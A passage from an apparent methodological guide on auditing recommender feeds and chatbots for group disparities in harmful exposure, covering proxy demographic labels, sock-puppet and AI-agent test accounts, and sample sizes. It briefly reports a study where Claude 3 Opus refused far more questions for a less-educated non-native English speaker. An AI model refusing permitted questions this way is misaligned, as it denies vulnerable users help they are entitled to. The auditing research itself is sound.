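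Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications in which people had stated their race, so the true gaps were known. The public data omit surnames, so they guessed race from the census tract alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps between white and Black or Hispanic applicants, and did so more as the threshold rose. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 percent. Weighting understated the gaps, because in most tracts lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

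Weighting is the better default for an exposure audit because it is biased only when exposure differs between groups among people with the same surname and address. Such differences are likely because recommender feeds respond to behaviour. If the auditor has good reason to think that members of A see more scams than members of B with the same surname and address, the true gap is at least as large as the weighted estimate. Otherwise, the auditor does not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

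### Bounds without an observed label

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that unless the proxy perfectly predicts either group membership or the outcome, more than one disparity between groups fits the records, however much data is collected. They derived the narrowest range of disparities that the records allow.

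The calculation is simple for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose 30 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B saw at least one scam last month, but the auditor has only the label that is right 80 percent of the time. Among the 3.2 million people labelled A, 800,000 saw a scam. Half of the people labelled A belong to A and half to B, so anywhere from none to all of those 800,000 could be members of A. Among the 6.8 million people labelled B, 1.4 million saw a scam, and anywhere from none to 400,000 of them could be members of A.

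Group A's total is therefore between zero and 1.2 million people, and group B makes up the rest of the 2.2 million. The ratio of A's rate to B's could be anywhere from 0 to 4.8. A much better label, correct for 90 percent of group A and 97.5 percent of group B, would still leave a range of 0.84 to 2.2.

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap but also included zero, so the data could not establish that a gap existed. When they assumed that approval rates and racial mix change smoothly with income, they could show that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same. These proxies predict race less well than BISG, so an audit with surnames could produce narrower ranges. In a second test, on doses of a blood-thinning drug, genetic markers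 predicted race well and the ranges were narrow.

### Small and overlapping groups

The same error rate distorts the estimate more when the group is smaller. Suppose group A had 200,000 members instead of 2 million, out of the same 10 million users. Labels that are right 80 percent of the time would correctly identify 160,000 of them but wrongly add 1.96 million others, so fewer than 8 percent of the people labelled A would belong to it. A true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.04.

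Estimates for overlapping groups combine the errors of several labels. Suppose half of each group are women, and women in the original group A see 0.8 scams a month while everyone else sees 0.4. The auditor guesses both ethnicity and gender, each with 80 percent accuracy and independent errors. Of the people labelled as women in group A, 40 percent would be women in group A, and the true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.3. An audit that compared only A with B, or only women with men, would miss that the extra exposure is confined to women in group A. If the auditor guesses ethnicity from surnames, the errors also depend on gender, because married names misplace women more often than men.

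Small groups also have fewer observations. OpenAI warns that its figures vary more for small subsets of messages, and the random noise it adds to protect privacy distorts small counts most. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) removes race and sex labels from complete data and compares the resulting audit with the full one. It also compares two full audits that differ only in their random starting points. Without the second comparison, an auditor may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the missing labels.

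### Legal and ethical limits

EU data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits processing data that reveal ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition covers data from which someone could deduce these traits, such as the name of a person's spouse. An auditor who uses surnames to guess ethnicity must therefore also qualify for an exception, even though a surname is not sensitive in itself.

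The rules also affect which labels a platform will have. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), finalised in September 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together EU privacy regulators, covers the Digital Services Act's ban on targeting ads through profiling with sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The EDPB also advises platforms not to store a user's estimated age permanently if their only basis is the Act's duty to protect minors. Both measures protect users, but they may leave an auditor with no ethnicity or age label to request.

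Guessing can also endanger the people in the data, since a file that lists thousands of users by probable religion or sexuality could expose them to a hostile government or employer. A wrong guess can do as much harm as a right one. Weighting reduces the risk because the auditor can calculate group averages without giving anyone a final label, then delete the individual probabilities. For sexuality, self-report is the only defensible source because the available proxies are mostly stereotypes. But refusing to infer anything can make an audit impossible. Without surnames and addresses, the regulator in the Ally case could not have compared what borrowers of different races paid.

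## Running a sock-puppet audit

An auditor using sock puppets doesn't have to guess which group each account represents, because the auditor decides what information the platform has about it. The auditor can then take accounts that differ in one chosen respect and compare what the system shows each of them.

### From paired testers to test accounts

The method is older than recommender feeds. Two people with matching incomes and references, one Black and one white, can test a landlord for discrimination by asking about the same flat and comparing the replies. Researchers test employers by sending them equivalent CVs under different names. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs, and those with typically white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black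 names.

The overview *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) traces software audits back to such studies. Teaching slides by Penn HCI, a University of Pennsylvania research group, give an early online example. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google was 25 percent more likely to show ads suggesting an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in an earlier paper that is also called *Auditing Algorithms*, sorted these audits into five designs.

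| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness for estimating exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the system's source code | Recommendations also depend on trained models and user data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users about their experience, for instance in a survey | People forget, and cannot report what they did not notice |
| Scraping audit | Sends a platform many automated queries | The queries come without a user's history |
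| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that act as users | The programs may not act like real users |
| Collaborative audit | Recruits real people as testers | The recruits may differ from other users |

### The procedure

On the invented video app, an audit has six steps.

1. Choose the personas. A persona is a description of the user an account stands for, such as a 35-year-old member of group A who lives in a particular city and follows football. Census and survey data help the auditor to avoid caricatures.
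2. Fix the signals that mark the group. The app can respond only to what it can observe or infer, such as the birth date entered at sign-up, the display name, the language setting and the location of the connection. Everything else should match across accounts.
3. Train the accounts. A new account has no history, so the app mostly shows it popular videos. The auditor gives it a history by having it watch, like or skip videos according to a rule written in advance.
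4. Record the outputs. The auditor saves every video the app shows, with its position and the time, because a link may be dead within weeks.
5. Classify the harm. Whoever applies the definition should not know which group's account received the video. If the definition depends on something about the recipient, the reviewer needs to know that but not the group.
6. Compare the groups. The auditor calculates a harmful share for each account and then compares the groups' averages. Early recommendations influence later ones, so 1,000 videos from one account are much weaker evidence than 100 videos from each of ten.

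The auditor should also check that the signals and the training reached the platform. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits, then used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of the test accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website. An auditor using the website could therefore conclude that likes have little effect when TikTok had never registered them.

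A sock-puppet audit estimates what share of videos are harmful, but not how many videos people watch, because the auditor decides how many each account watches. To calculate harmful exposures per person, the auditor has to get usage data from another source.

### How much identical accounts differ

Recommender feeds are partly random, so even identical accounts can see different videos. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, measured this with pairs of identical accounts that scrolled through the feed at the same time without liking or following anything. Between 66 and 70 percent of the posts differed. The same difference between one account from group A and one from group B would therefore not be evidence that the recommender treats the groups differently.

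Identical twin accounts provide a baseline for how much results differ without personalisation. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), an audit of Amazon, gave each control account a twin and attributed a difference to personalisation only if it was larger than the difference between twins. The twins have to run at the same time because the stock of videos changes daily.

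An audit needs more than one pair of identical accounts, because the similarity between their feeds varies. Mosnar and colleagues found that the feeds of accounts with the same settings and behaviour were 11 percent similar on average, with a range of 2 to 28 percent. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) therefore ran at least four identical sets of puppets for every setting they tested. They counted as an effect only the amount by which differences between settings exceeded differences among identical sets.

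The baseline can also change over time. Mosnar and colleagues found 10 percent similarity between identical accounts in 2025, compared with 35 percent in Boeker and Urman's data from 2021, and concluded that TikTok's recommendations had become more diverse. But the earlier figure counts posts that both accounts saw, while the later one compares the posts' hashtags, so part of the drop may come from the change in measure.

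An exposure audit should compare the share of harmful videos that twin accounts receive, because two feeds can have no videos in common and still contain equally many scams. Suppose four identical accounts with group B's settings each receive 10,000 videos on the invented app, including 10, 20, 20 and 30 scams respectively. The average is 0.20 percent, which is group B's true share. An account with group A's settings also receives 10,000 videos, including 10 scams, or 0.10 percent, which is group A's true share. But one of the group B accounts also received 10 scams, so a single account from group A cannot establish a gap. The number of accounts needed depends on how rare the harm is.

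### Changing the attribute, the behaviour or both

The auditor can give the accounts different group signals but the same behaviour, or give each group's accounts the behaviour typical of that group as well. The two designs answer different questions and can give opposite results. Suppose the auditor of the video app runs every combination and finds these harmful shares:

| | Behaves like a typical member of A | Behaves like a typical member of B |
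|---|---|---|
| Signals mark the account as A | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| Signals mark the account as B | 0.08% | 0.20% |

With behaviour held constant, marking an account as A raises its harmful share by a quarter, whichever behaviour it has. This is equivalent to the landlord test, and it suggests that the app treats the group worse. When signals and behaviour change together, group A's harmful share is 0.10 percent, half of group B's 0.20 percent. Members of A watch fewer of the videos that lead to loan scams than members of B do, which outweighs the app's response to their group. But they receive three times as many videos as members of B, so they see 1.5 times as many scams per person.

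A regulator investigating discrimination needs the comparison with behaviour held constant. An auditor estimating how harm is spread needs the combined comparison, which is only as good as the evidence about how each group behaves. Separating the app's effect from users' behaviour is also artificial over long periods, because the app influences behaviour. If members of A watch few videos about loans partly because the app seldom recommended them, some of what looks like behaviour is an effect of the app's earlier recommendations.

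### Training by watch history on YouTube

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) varied only the sock puppets' behaviour. They trained 100,000 puppets, each on 100 videos of one political leaning, from very left to very right, and played each video for 30 seconds. They estimated a video's leaning from whether the people who shared it on Twitter followed mostly left-wing or right-wing public figures. They then recorded each puppet's YouTube homepage, started the puppet on a randomly chosen training video and followed the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 steps.

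The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5 percent of the very-right puppets, and very left-wing for 58 percent of the very-left ones. Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These made up only 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, but 36.1 percent of the puppets saw at least one along the trail.

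The choice of denominator also affects the comparison between groups. Dividing the published counts by each group's total recommendations gives a harmful share of about 1.4 percent for the very-right puppets and 1.0 percent for the centrist ones, a disparity ratio of 1.4. The shares of puppets that encountered at least one such recommendation are 40 and 32 percent, a ratio of 1.25.

These figures describe someone who accepts every recommendation, which few people do. They are also probably too low for the later steps, because the lists of channels covered 37.9 percent of recommended channels at the first step but only 21.6 percent at the twentieth, and Haroon and colleagues could not count a problematic channel that nobody had listed.

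### Design choices that change the findings

Audits of the same platform often disagree. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations favoured right-wing videos, while another 2023 audit, by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that they leaned left. Chandio and colleagues suspected that the audits' methods were partly responsible, and tested one methodological choice at a time.

In one audit, each puppet first watched 32 training videos, which were either fringe videos, such as ones on flat-earth theories, or popular videos on the same topics. It then watched one starting video, again either fringe or popular, and followed the recommendations for ten steps. The starting video influenced the recommendations more than the training videos did. Changing it altered the average number of views of the recommended videos by 1.5 million or 2.9 million, depending on the training, beyond the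 variation among identical puppets. Changing the training set altered it by 0.8 million or 1.8 million. Recommendations also became less popular with each puppet's depth in the chain, averaging 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million at the tenth.

Other choices made no significant difference. Logged-in puppets received recommendations similar to those of puppets that YouTube could recognise only by a browser cookie. Watching 10 percent of each training video had about the same effect as watching 25 percent, and so on up to the whole video. Chandio and colleagues recommend both shortcuts to save money, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used only four sets of recommendations per setting. For watching half of a video instead of a quarter, the confidence interval ran from 3.5 million fewer views to 1.5 million more, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as that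 of the starting video.

Findings about one platform may not apply to another, and they may not last. Mosnar and colleagues found that the time an account spends watching a video influenced TikTok's recommendations most. Three and a half years earlier, Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator mattered most, though follows that failed to register in the later audit may explain part of the change. If auditors publish their code, settings and recorded videos, others can tell whether the platform changed or only the method did. Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct missing parts of one earlier audit's code, and another audit's code was no longer available.

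### AI agents as test users

Scripted accounts behave crudely, for instance by liking every video with a certain hashtag. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and on political types defined by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the persona and the text and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts browsed X for 24 days, starting on Election Day in November 2024.

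The design holds behaviour constant while changing what X can see. Morosini and colleagues call the quantity they estimate the policy-conditional signal response:

*Response = average outcome with signal 1 and behaviour rule π − average outcome with signal 0 and the same rule π*

Here π is the persona's instructions, and the outcome might be the share of toxic posts. Each persona had 80 planned accounts, split equally into a baseline group and three groups that each differed from it in one signal: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the state from which the account connected. All the accounts used both X's algorithmic feed, For You, and its chronological feed, Following.

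Across 200,000 exposures, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the chronological feed and were 39 percent more common in the algorithmic one. They were 80 percent more common for left-leaning personas, with no significant difference for right-leaning personas. Each comparison is relative to the group's own chronological feed, so these figures don't establish that left-leaning personas saw more toxic posts than right-leaning ones.

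Changing a signal had little effect on average. Morosini and colleagues ran 18 tests across all personas. Two were significant, but neither remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 results were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and tests on all personas together indicated real effects on every outcome. The most likely explanation is that the same signal raises exposure for some personas and lowers it for others, so the effects cancel out on average. But with at most 20 accounts in each group, the audit cannot reliably identify which personas X treats differently.

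X may also have missed some of the signals. Nobody outside the company knows whether it infers gender from display names. One persona's location changed from one place in California to another, so X would have seen the same state both times.

*AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that can work on many platforms. An auditor demonstrates basic actions such as searching and swiping, and the agent learns to repeat them when the page layout changes. The agent searches for its assigned topics and reacts to the results, then browses the homepage while the system records what it receives. To test for unfairness, the agent watches equal amounts of content on two topics, such as scientific rumours and serious technology, and the system reports a risk if the two topics' shares of later recommendations differ by more than a threshold.

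*AuditAgent* describes the design but gives no audit results. Its unfairness measure compares topics, so an auditor interested in groups of people would need to run agents with different personas and compare their harmful shares. The threshold also needs to be justified, because if identical agents often differ by five percentage points, a three-point threshold will lead auditors to mistake chance differences for risks.

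### Swapping names and ages in chatbots

Chatbot tests need less preparation because there is no feed to train. The auditor sends the same prompt with different signals, such as the user's name, stated age or language. A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the auditor runs each version several times to measure that variation.

In its 2024 study of names, OpenAI replayed requests to ChatGPT under different names and had a language model compare the answers. Overall, the quality of the answers did not differ by name. Fewer than 1 percent of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype, so the share of all answers affected was smaller still. The language model agreed with human raters more than 90 percent of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on ethnic ones, so the ethnic results are less certain. The study covers only older models.

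Other tests tell the model more about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short invented biographies before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from that year, refused to answer about 11 percent of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election test compared languages in the same way.

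The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 for its report *Fake Friend*. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses to 60 prompts harmful. This is strong evidence that the safeguards failed for these prompts, but it doesn't show how often teenagers get harmful responses, because the researchers chose prompts likely to produce harm. To find out whether age made a difference, an auditor would have to send the same prompts from adult accounts.

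A sock-puppet audit measures how a system responds to a given persona. Changing only the name keeps the wording constant, but people from different groups may phrase questions differently or ask about different things. The system may also not act on the persona as written. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their activity, so ChatGPT may treat an account as an adult's even if its owner entered a teenager's birth date.

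### Costs and blocked accounts

Repeating the TikTok audits took Mosnar and colleagues about nine person-months. The site's code changed several times during the work, and they had to repair their program each time. Chandio and colleagues paid Google $8 a month for each account. At that price, 100,000 accounts would cost $800,000 a month. Haroon and colleagues never logged their puppets in, because verifying a phone number for each would have been too difficult.

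Platforms try to stop automated accounts because spammers and fraudsters use them too. KInIT's *Hidden struggles of auditing social platforms*, a blog post by the Slovak institute where Mosnar and colleagues work, argues that researchers will keep running into these defences until platforms offer another way to audit them. It also describes shadow bans, in which a platform lets an account keep browsing but hides its activity from others without telling the owner. TikTok banned five of the accounts in the TikTok audit before it ended and 15 more afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers dropped the country from the audit.

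Blocked accounts leave missing data, which biases the comparison if blocking depends on the group or on what the account does. Suppose the auditor of the video app runs 20 accounts for each group, and the app blocks five of group A's and one of group B's. The remaining accounts have an average harmful share of 0.10 percent in group A and 0.20 percent in group B, a disparity ratio of 0.50. If the auditor assumes that no blocked account would have exceeded 0.30 percent, the highest share in any remaining account, group A's average lies between 0.075 and 0.15 percent and group B's between 0.19 and 0.205 percent. The ratio is then between 0.37 and 0.79, so group A's harmful share is lower in every case, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

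Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, but verification problems at sign-up left only 826, which were active for 13 days on average. They found no sign that X stopped accounts with changed signals sooner than the others. They also argue that failures at sign-up reduce precision without causing bias, since accounts with the same persona and signals are interchangeable. That is right when comparing accounts within one persona and set of signals, but an average across personas gives less weight to those that lost more accounts, so an auditor should publish the losses for each persona.

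### Terms of service and ethics

Many platforms forbid automated collection in their terms of service. Boeker and Urman argued that TikTok's terms banned it only for commercial purposes, so their academic audit was allowed. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and cited a US court decision in a case brought by Sandvig, which they read as letting researchers break platforms' terms for research. University lawyers reviewed the YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues and found legal precedent in its favour. These are views on particular projects, mostly under US law, and a platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, so an auditor should get legal advice before starting.

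University ethics boards usually exempt such audits from full review because the audits have no human subjects, but sock puppets can still affect people who use the platform. Their views and likes can make a post look more popular, and advertisers may pay for ads that no customer saw. The agents on X liked about 14,000 posts, though they never posted anything. Chandio and colleagues skipped ads where they could and did not interact with other users. In the loan-scam audit, watching a scam to the end could help it reach real people, so an account should move on once it has recorded the video, unless watching is part of the behaviour being tested.

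## What sock-puppet results say about real users

A sock puppet's harmful share describes an account that follows its instructions exactly. Real people scroll past some videos and linger on others, close the app when they get bored, and reach some videos through searches, subscriptions or links from other sites. To estimate how many loan scams the members of group A see, an auditor has to connect the puppets' results to how those members behave.

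Sock puppets can go much further down a chain of recommendations than most real users would. In the YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues, the puppets followed every recommendation, and recommendations from problematic channels were most common at the tenth step. If four in five real viewers accepted each recommendation, only about one in nine would get that far.

The videos an account receives also depend on what it does. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. An AI model judged a sample of the videos against TikTok's list of banned and adults-only content. For the French 19-year-old accounts, about 7 percent of the videos in the feed were harmful, compared with 50 percent of the results when the accounts searched for terms such as "casino"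 and "fights". If such searches supplied 2 percent of what a real 19-year-old watched, the harmful share would be about 8 percent, and if they supplied 20 percent, it would be about 15 percent. Sock-puppet accounts cannot show how much of real users' viewing comes from such searches.

Saffari and Pierri regard their results as upper bounds on what TikTok can serve to accounts with simple habits. The results may not be upper bounds, though, because TikTok responds to how long people watch, and the test accounts moved on after a second or less. A teenager who watches dieting videos to the end could receive more of them than the accounts did.

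### Following every recommendation

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show that two seemingly contradictory findings about YouTube could both be right. Sock-puppet audits found that recommendations led towards partisan and conspiratorial videos, while studies of real browsing records found that people often reached extreme videos from other websites.

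The simulation had 600 users and 600 items, which ranged from far left to far right. Extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offered each user 20 items at a time, based on what similar users had consumed. When users picked at random from these 20, extreme items became more common. For users who began with one far-right item, far-right items rose from about 13 percent of recommendations to about 17 percent over 20 steps. When users picked according to their own tastes, they consumed no more extreme items than they would have by choosing freely from the whole catalogue.

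The recommender in the simulation favoured niche items, but most users passed them over. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits are of limited use for measuring how common a problem is unless they model users' choices. They tried only one set of parameters and offer the simulation as a possible explanation, not a realistic model of YouTube.

Sock puppets can understate exposure as well as overstate it. Someone who subscribes to an extremist channel receives videos that a puppet following the feed may never see.

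### Replaying real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined puppets with real users' viewing histories. They took 125 histories of 120 YouTube videos each from a panel run by the research company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022.

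For each real person's watch history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the remaining 60 videos in the history. Of the other three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar and one chose a random video from the homepage. The difference between what the bot copying the person watched and what one of the other three watched is an estimate of what the person's own choices added.

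The real histories were more partisan than the recommendations. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos had mostly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

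Going by these results, a puppet that copied a heavy far-right viewer's viewing history and then followed recommendations would understate how much partisan content that person watches, whereas the usual worry is that puppets overstate it.

However, people had chosen many of the videos in their histories from earlier recommendations, so part of what the method attributes to the user may be YouTube's past influence. The panel also left out phones, and the bots watched each video for half as long as the real person had. The study measured partisanship, which is not a harm in itself. To adapt the method to loan scams, the auditor of the video app would need its users' real viewing histories.

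### How realistic a test account has to be

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested two common shortcuts on a simulated version of Twitter. They used timelines from volunteers who had installed a browser add-on to train models that predict likes and retweets. They then generated two feeds for each of 6,363 real French accounts, one ranked by predicted engagement and one in chronological order.

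The first shortcut is to let puppets follow only a few accounts. For accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, the median post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit whose puppets followed few accounts would have found a gap of about two hours when the real one was nearly four.

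The second shortcut, reading only the top of the feed, had the opposite effect. Ranking reduced author diversity by 40 percent in the first ten posts, but by 30 percent at realistic session lengths, which had a median of 30 posts. The simulation leaves out how feeds adapt to users over time, so these numbers don't transfer to the real platform, but they show that an unrealistic setting can bias an audit in either direction.

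Across all users, ranking favoured politicians on the right, but within political groups it mostly favoured politicians who shared the user's views. An audit's overall result can therefore depend on how many accounts of each type the auditor runs.

AI agents are more flexible than scripts, but their behaviour can also be unrealistic. Morosini and colleagues told their agents on X to like a post, follow its author or read the replies at least once every five posts. The volunteers in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data liked about one post in 180 and retweeted even fewer. X may therefore have learned about the agents' interests faster than it would about an ordinary person's, although the two figures count different actions and the volunteers were not typical users. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that researchers should benchmark such simulated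 users against real behaviour before relying on them.

### The defence of puppets

Haroon and colleagues accept that real users don't click on every recommendation. They wanted to isolate the algorithm's effect, which real viewing records mix with the effect of users' own choices. Morosini and colleagues go further and argue that an agent doesn't have to imitate a person faithfully, as long as it behaves the same way in every account and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. If the agent's quirks raise the harmful share by the same amount for both groups, they cancel out when the auditor subtracts one group's figure from the other's.

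This is a good defence of comparisons between signals, but not of estimates of levels. If a quirk adds 0.10 percentage points to the harmful shares of both groups in the video app, the difference is still 0.10 points, but the disparity ratio changes from 0.50 to 0.67. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' habits may have affected how strongly X amplified content.

Auditors can also use sock puppets to find a risk before many people encounter it. An auditor can open an account posing as a 13-year-old on the day an app launches a feature, without asking a child to watch videos about self-harm. Puppets make rare users easier to study too. Only 17 of the 24,871 histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues assembled belonged to the heaviest far-right viewers, so an ordinary survey would find hardly any such people. But an auditor can create as many accounts like theirs as the budget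 allows.

A puppet that receives harmful videos proves that the system can deliver them to an account that behaves that way, but receiving none proves much less because the auditor may not have tried the behaviour that leads to them.

### Results that expire

In July 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that its bots on TikTok had quickly ended up in "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Within half an hour, one set up to show an interest in sadness was getting many depressing videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022).

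Mosnar and colleagues' TikTok audit disagreed with earlier work about which actions matter most. They ran some of their own tests twice within a short period and found no significant differences, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But TikTok's algorithm, its stock of videos and the audit method had all changed since the earlier studies, and the researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

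The choice of similarity measure also affected the findings. When the measure compared all the hashtags on two videos, feeds in the United States were 25 to 38 percent similar to each other, and most feeds from other countries were about a tenth as similar. When it required only one matching hashtag, the figures were 80 to 90 percent and about 65 percent. Location seems to dominate the feed on the first measure and to have a moderate effect on the second.

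KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* calls for continuous audits that apply the same method across several platforms. For exposure estimates, the share of harmful content in the puppets' feeds and the data on real users' behaviour should also come from the same period. If an auditor combines this month's feeds with last year's habits, the estimate may not match the exposure of any real population.

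### Weighting personas by real behaviour

To estimate a group's exposure from sock-puppet results, the auditor needs three figures for each persona: the share of the group that behaves like it, how much those people use the platform, and the share of content shown to the puppets that was harmful.

*Harmful exposures per person = sum over personas of (share of group × usage × harmful share)*

For group A in the video app, the figures might be:

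| Persona | Share of group A | Videos per month | Harmful share | Scams per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for loans, watches a lot | 10% | 1,000 | 0.35% | 3.5 |
| Watches a lot, no loan searches | 40% | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Watches little | 50% | 200 | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| Whole group | 100% | 600 | 0.10% | 0.6 |

The weighted result, 0.6 scams per person, is the true figure for group A. An auditor who weighted the three personas equally would get a harmful share of 0.15 percent, or 0.9 scams per person at 600 videos a month.

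The result depends heavily on the first row. If loan searchers made up 5 percent of group A instead of 10, with the difference going to the second persona, the average would be 0.45 scams. At 20 percent it would be 0.9. Group B's average is 0.4, so group A is worse off throughout this range, but the auditor needs good evidence that the real share falls within it.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues chose 93 of their 125 histories from far-right viewers, who account for about 1 percent of all histories, because a proportional sample would have contained only one or two of them. They then weighted the results back to the true proportions, since unweighted averages would mostly describe this small minority.

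The auditor needs measurements of how long people watch, what they skip, how often they like or follow, and how they reach each video. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds to design its test accounts and found that nearly all like, follow and share. A survey is weaker evidence of how often they do these things than of whether they do them. Experiments can measure choice directly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), participants watched or skipped a YouTube video and then picked the next one from four. Browsing panels and user-donated records cover longer periods.

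All of these figures must be available separately for each group, since members of A may search for loans more often than members of B. Weighting also cannot correct for a missing persona. If some members of A mostly open videos from links in a messaging app and no puppet does, the estimate will leave out the scams those members see.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose the auditor runs 20 accounts for one persona from each group, and each account records 1,000 videos. If scams make up 0.10 percent of the videos shown to one group and 0.20 percent of those shown to the other, the auditor should expect 20 scams among the first group's 20,000 videos and 40 among the second's. If every video were an independent draw, that difference would be statistically significant.

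But videos shown to the same account are not independent, because an account that receives one loan scam is more likely to receive others. The within-account correlation measures this. It is 0 if videos from one account are no more alike than videos from different accounts, and 1 if each account receives only scams or none. The standard correction is:

*Equivalent independent videos = total videos ÷ (1 + (videos per account − 1) × correlation)*

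With a correlation of 0.01, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so 20,000 videos carry as much information as about 1,800 independent ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups then runs from −0.15 to 0.35 percentage points, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher share.

For a rare harm, even a correlation of 0.01 implies very uneven exposure. It would arise, for instance, if one account received 15 of the 20 scams, another received two, three received one each and the other 15 accounts received none. The total then depends mainly on whether the sample happens to include an account like the first.

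The auditor needs the equivalent of about 23,500 independent videos per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Longer recordings barely help, because at this correlation each account provides at most as much information as 100 independent videos.

| Accounts per group | Videos per account | Total videos per group | Equivalent independent videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,800 |
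| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 260 | 1,000 | 260,000 | 23,700 |
| 470 | 100 | 47,000 | 23,600 |

The last design needs the most accounts but less than a fifth as many recordings as the one above it, so the better choice depends on whether accounts or recordings cost more. The auditor also needs enough time to train the accounts, because 100 videos from an untrained account would mostly show what the app recommends to new users.

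The correlation is unknown before the audit, so the auditor should estimate it in a pilot with many accounts. Saffari and Pierri recalculated their intervals by resampling whole accounts and found that most hardly changed. However, they had labelled only a few dozen videos per account in each phase, so clustering could have little effect on the intervals. They also had only three accounts for each combination of country and age, which is too few to show how much accounts differ.

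### Testing many differences

An audit that compares several harms, groups and places can find differences by chance. Even if an app treated everyone alike, an auditor who ran 18 independent tests at the usual 5 percent significance level would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one significant result.

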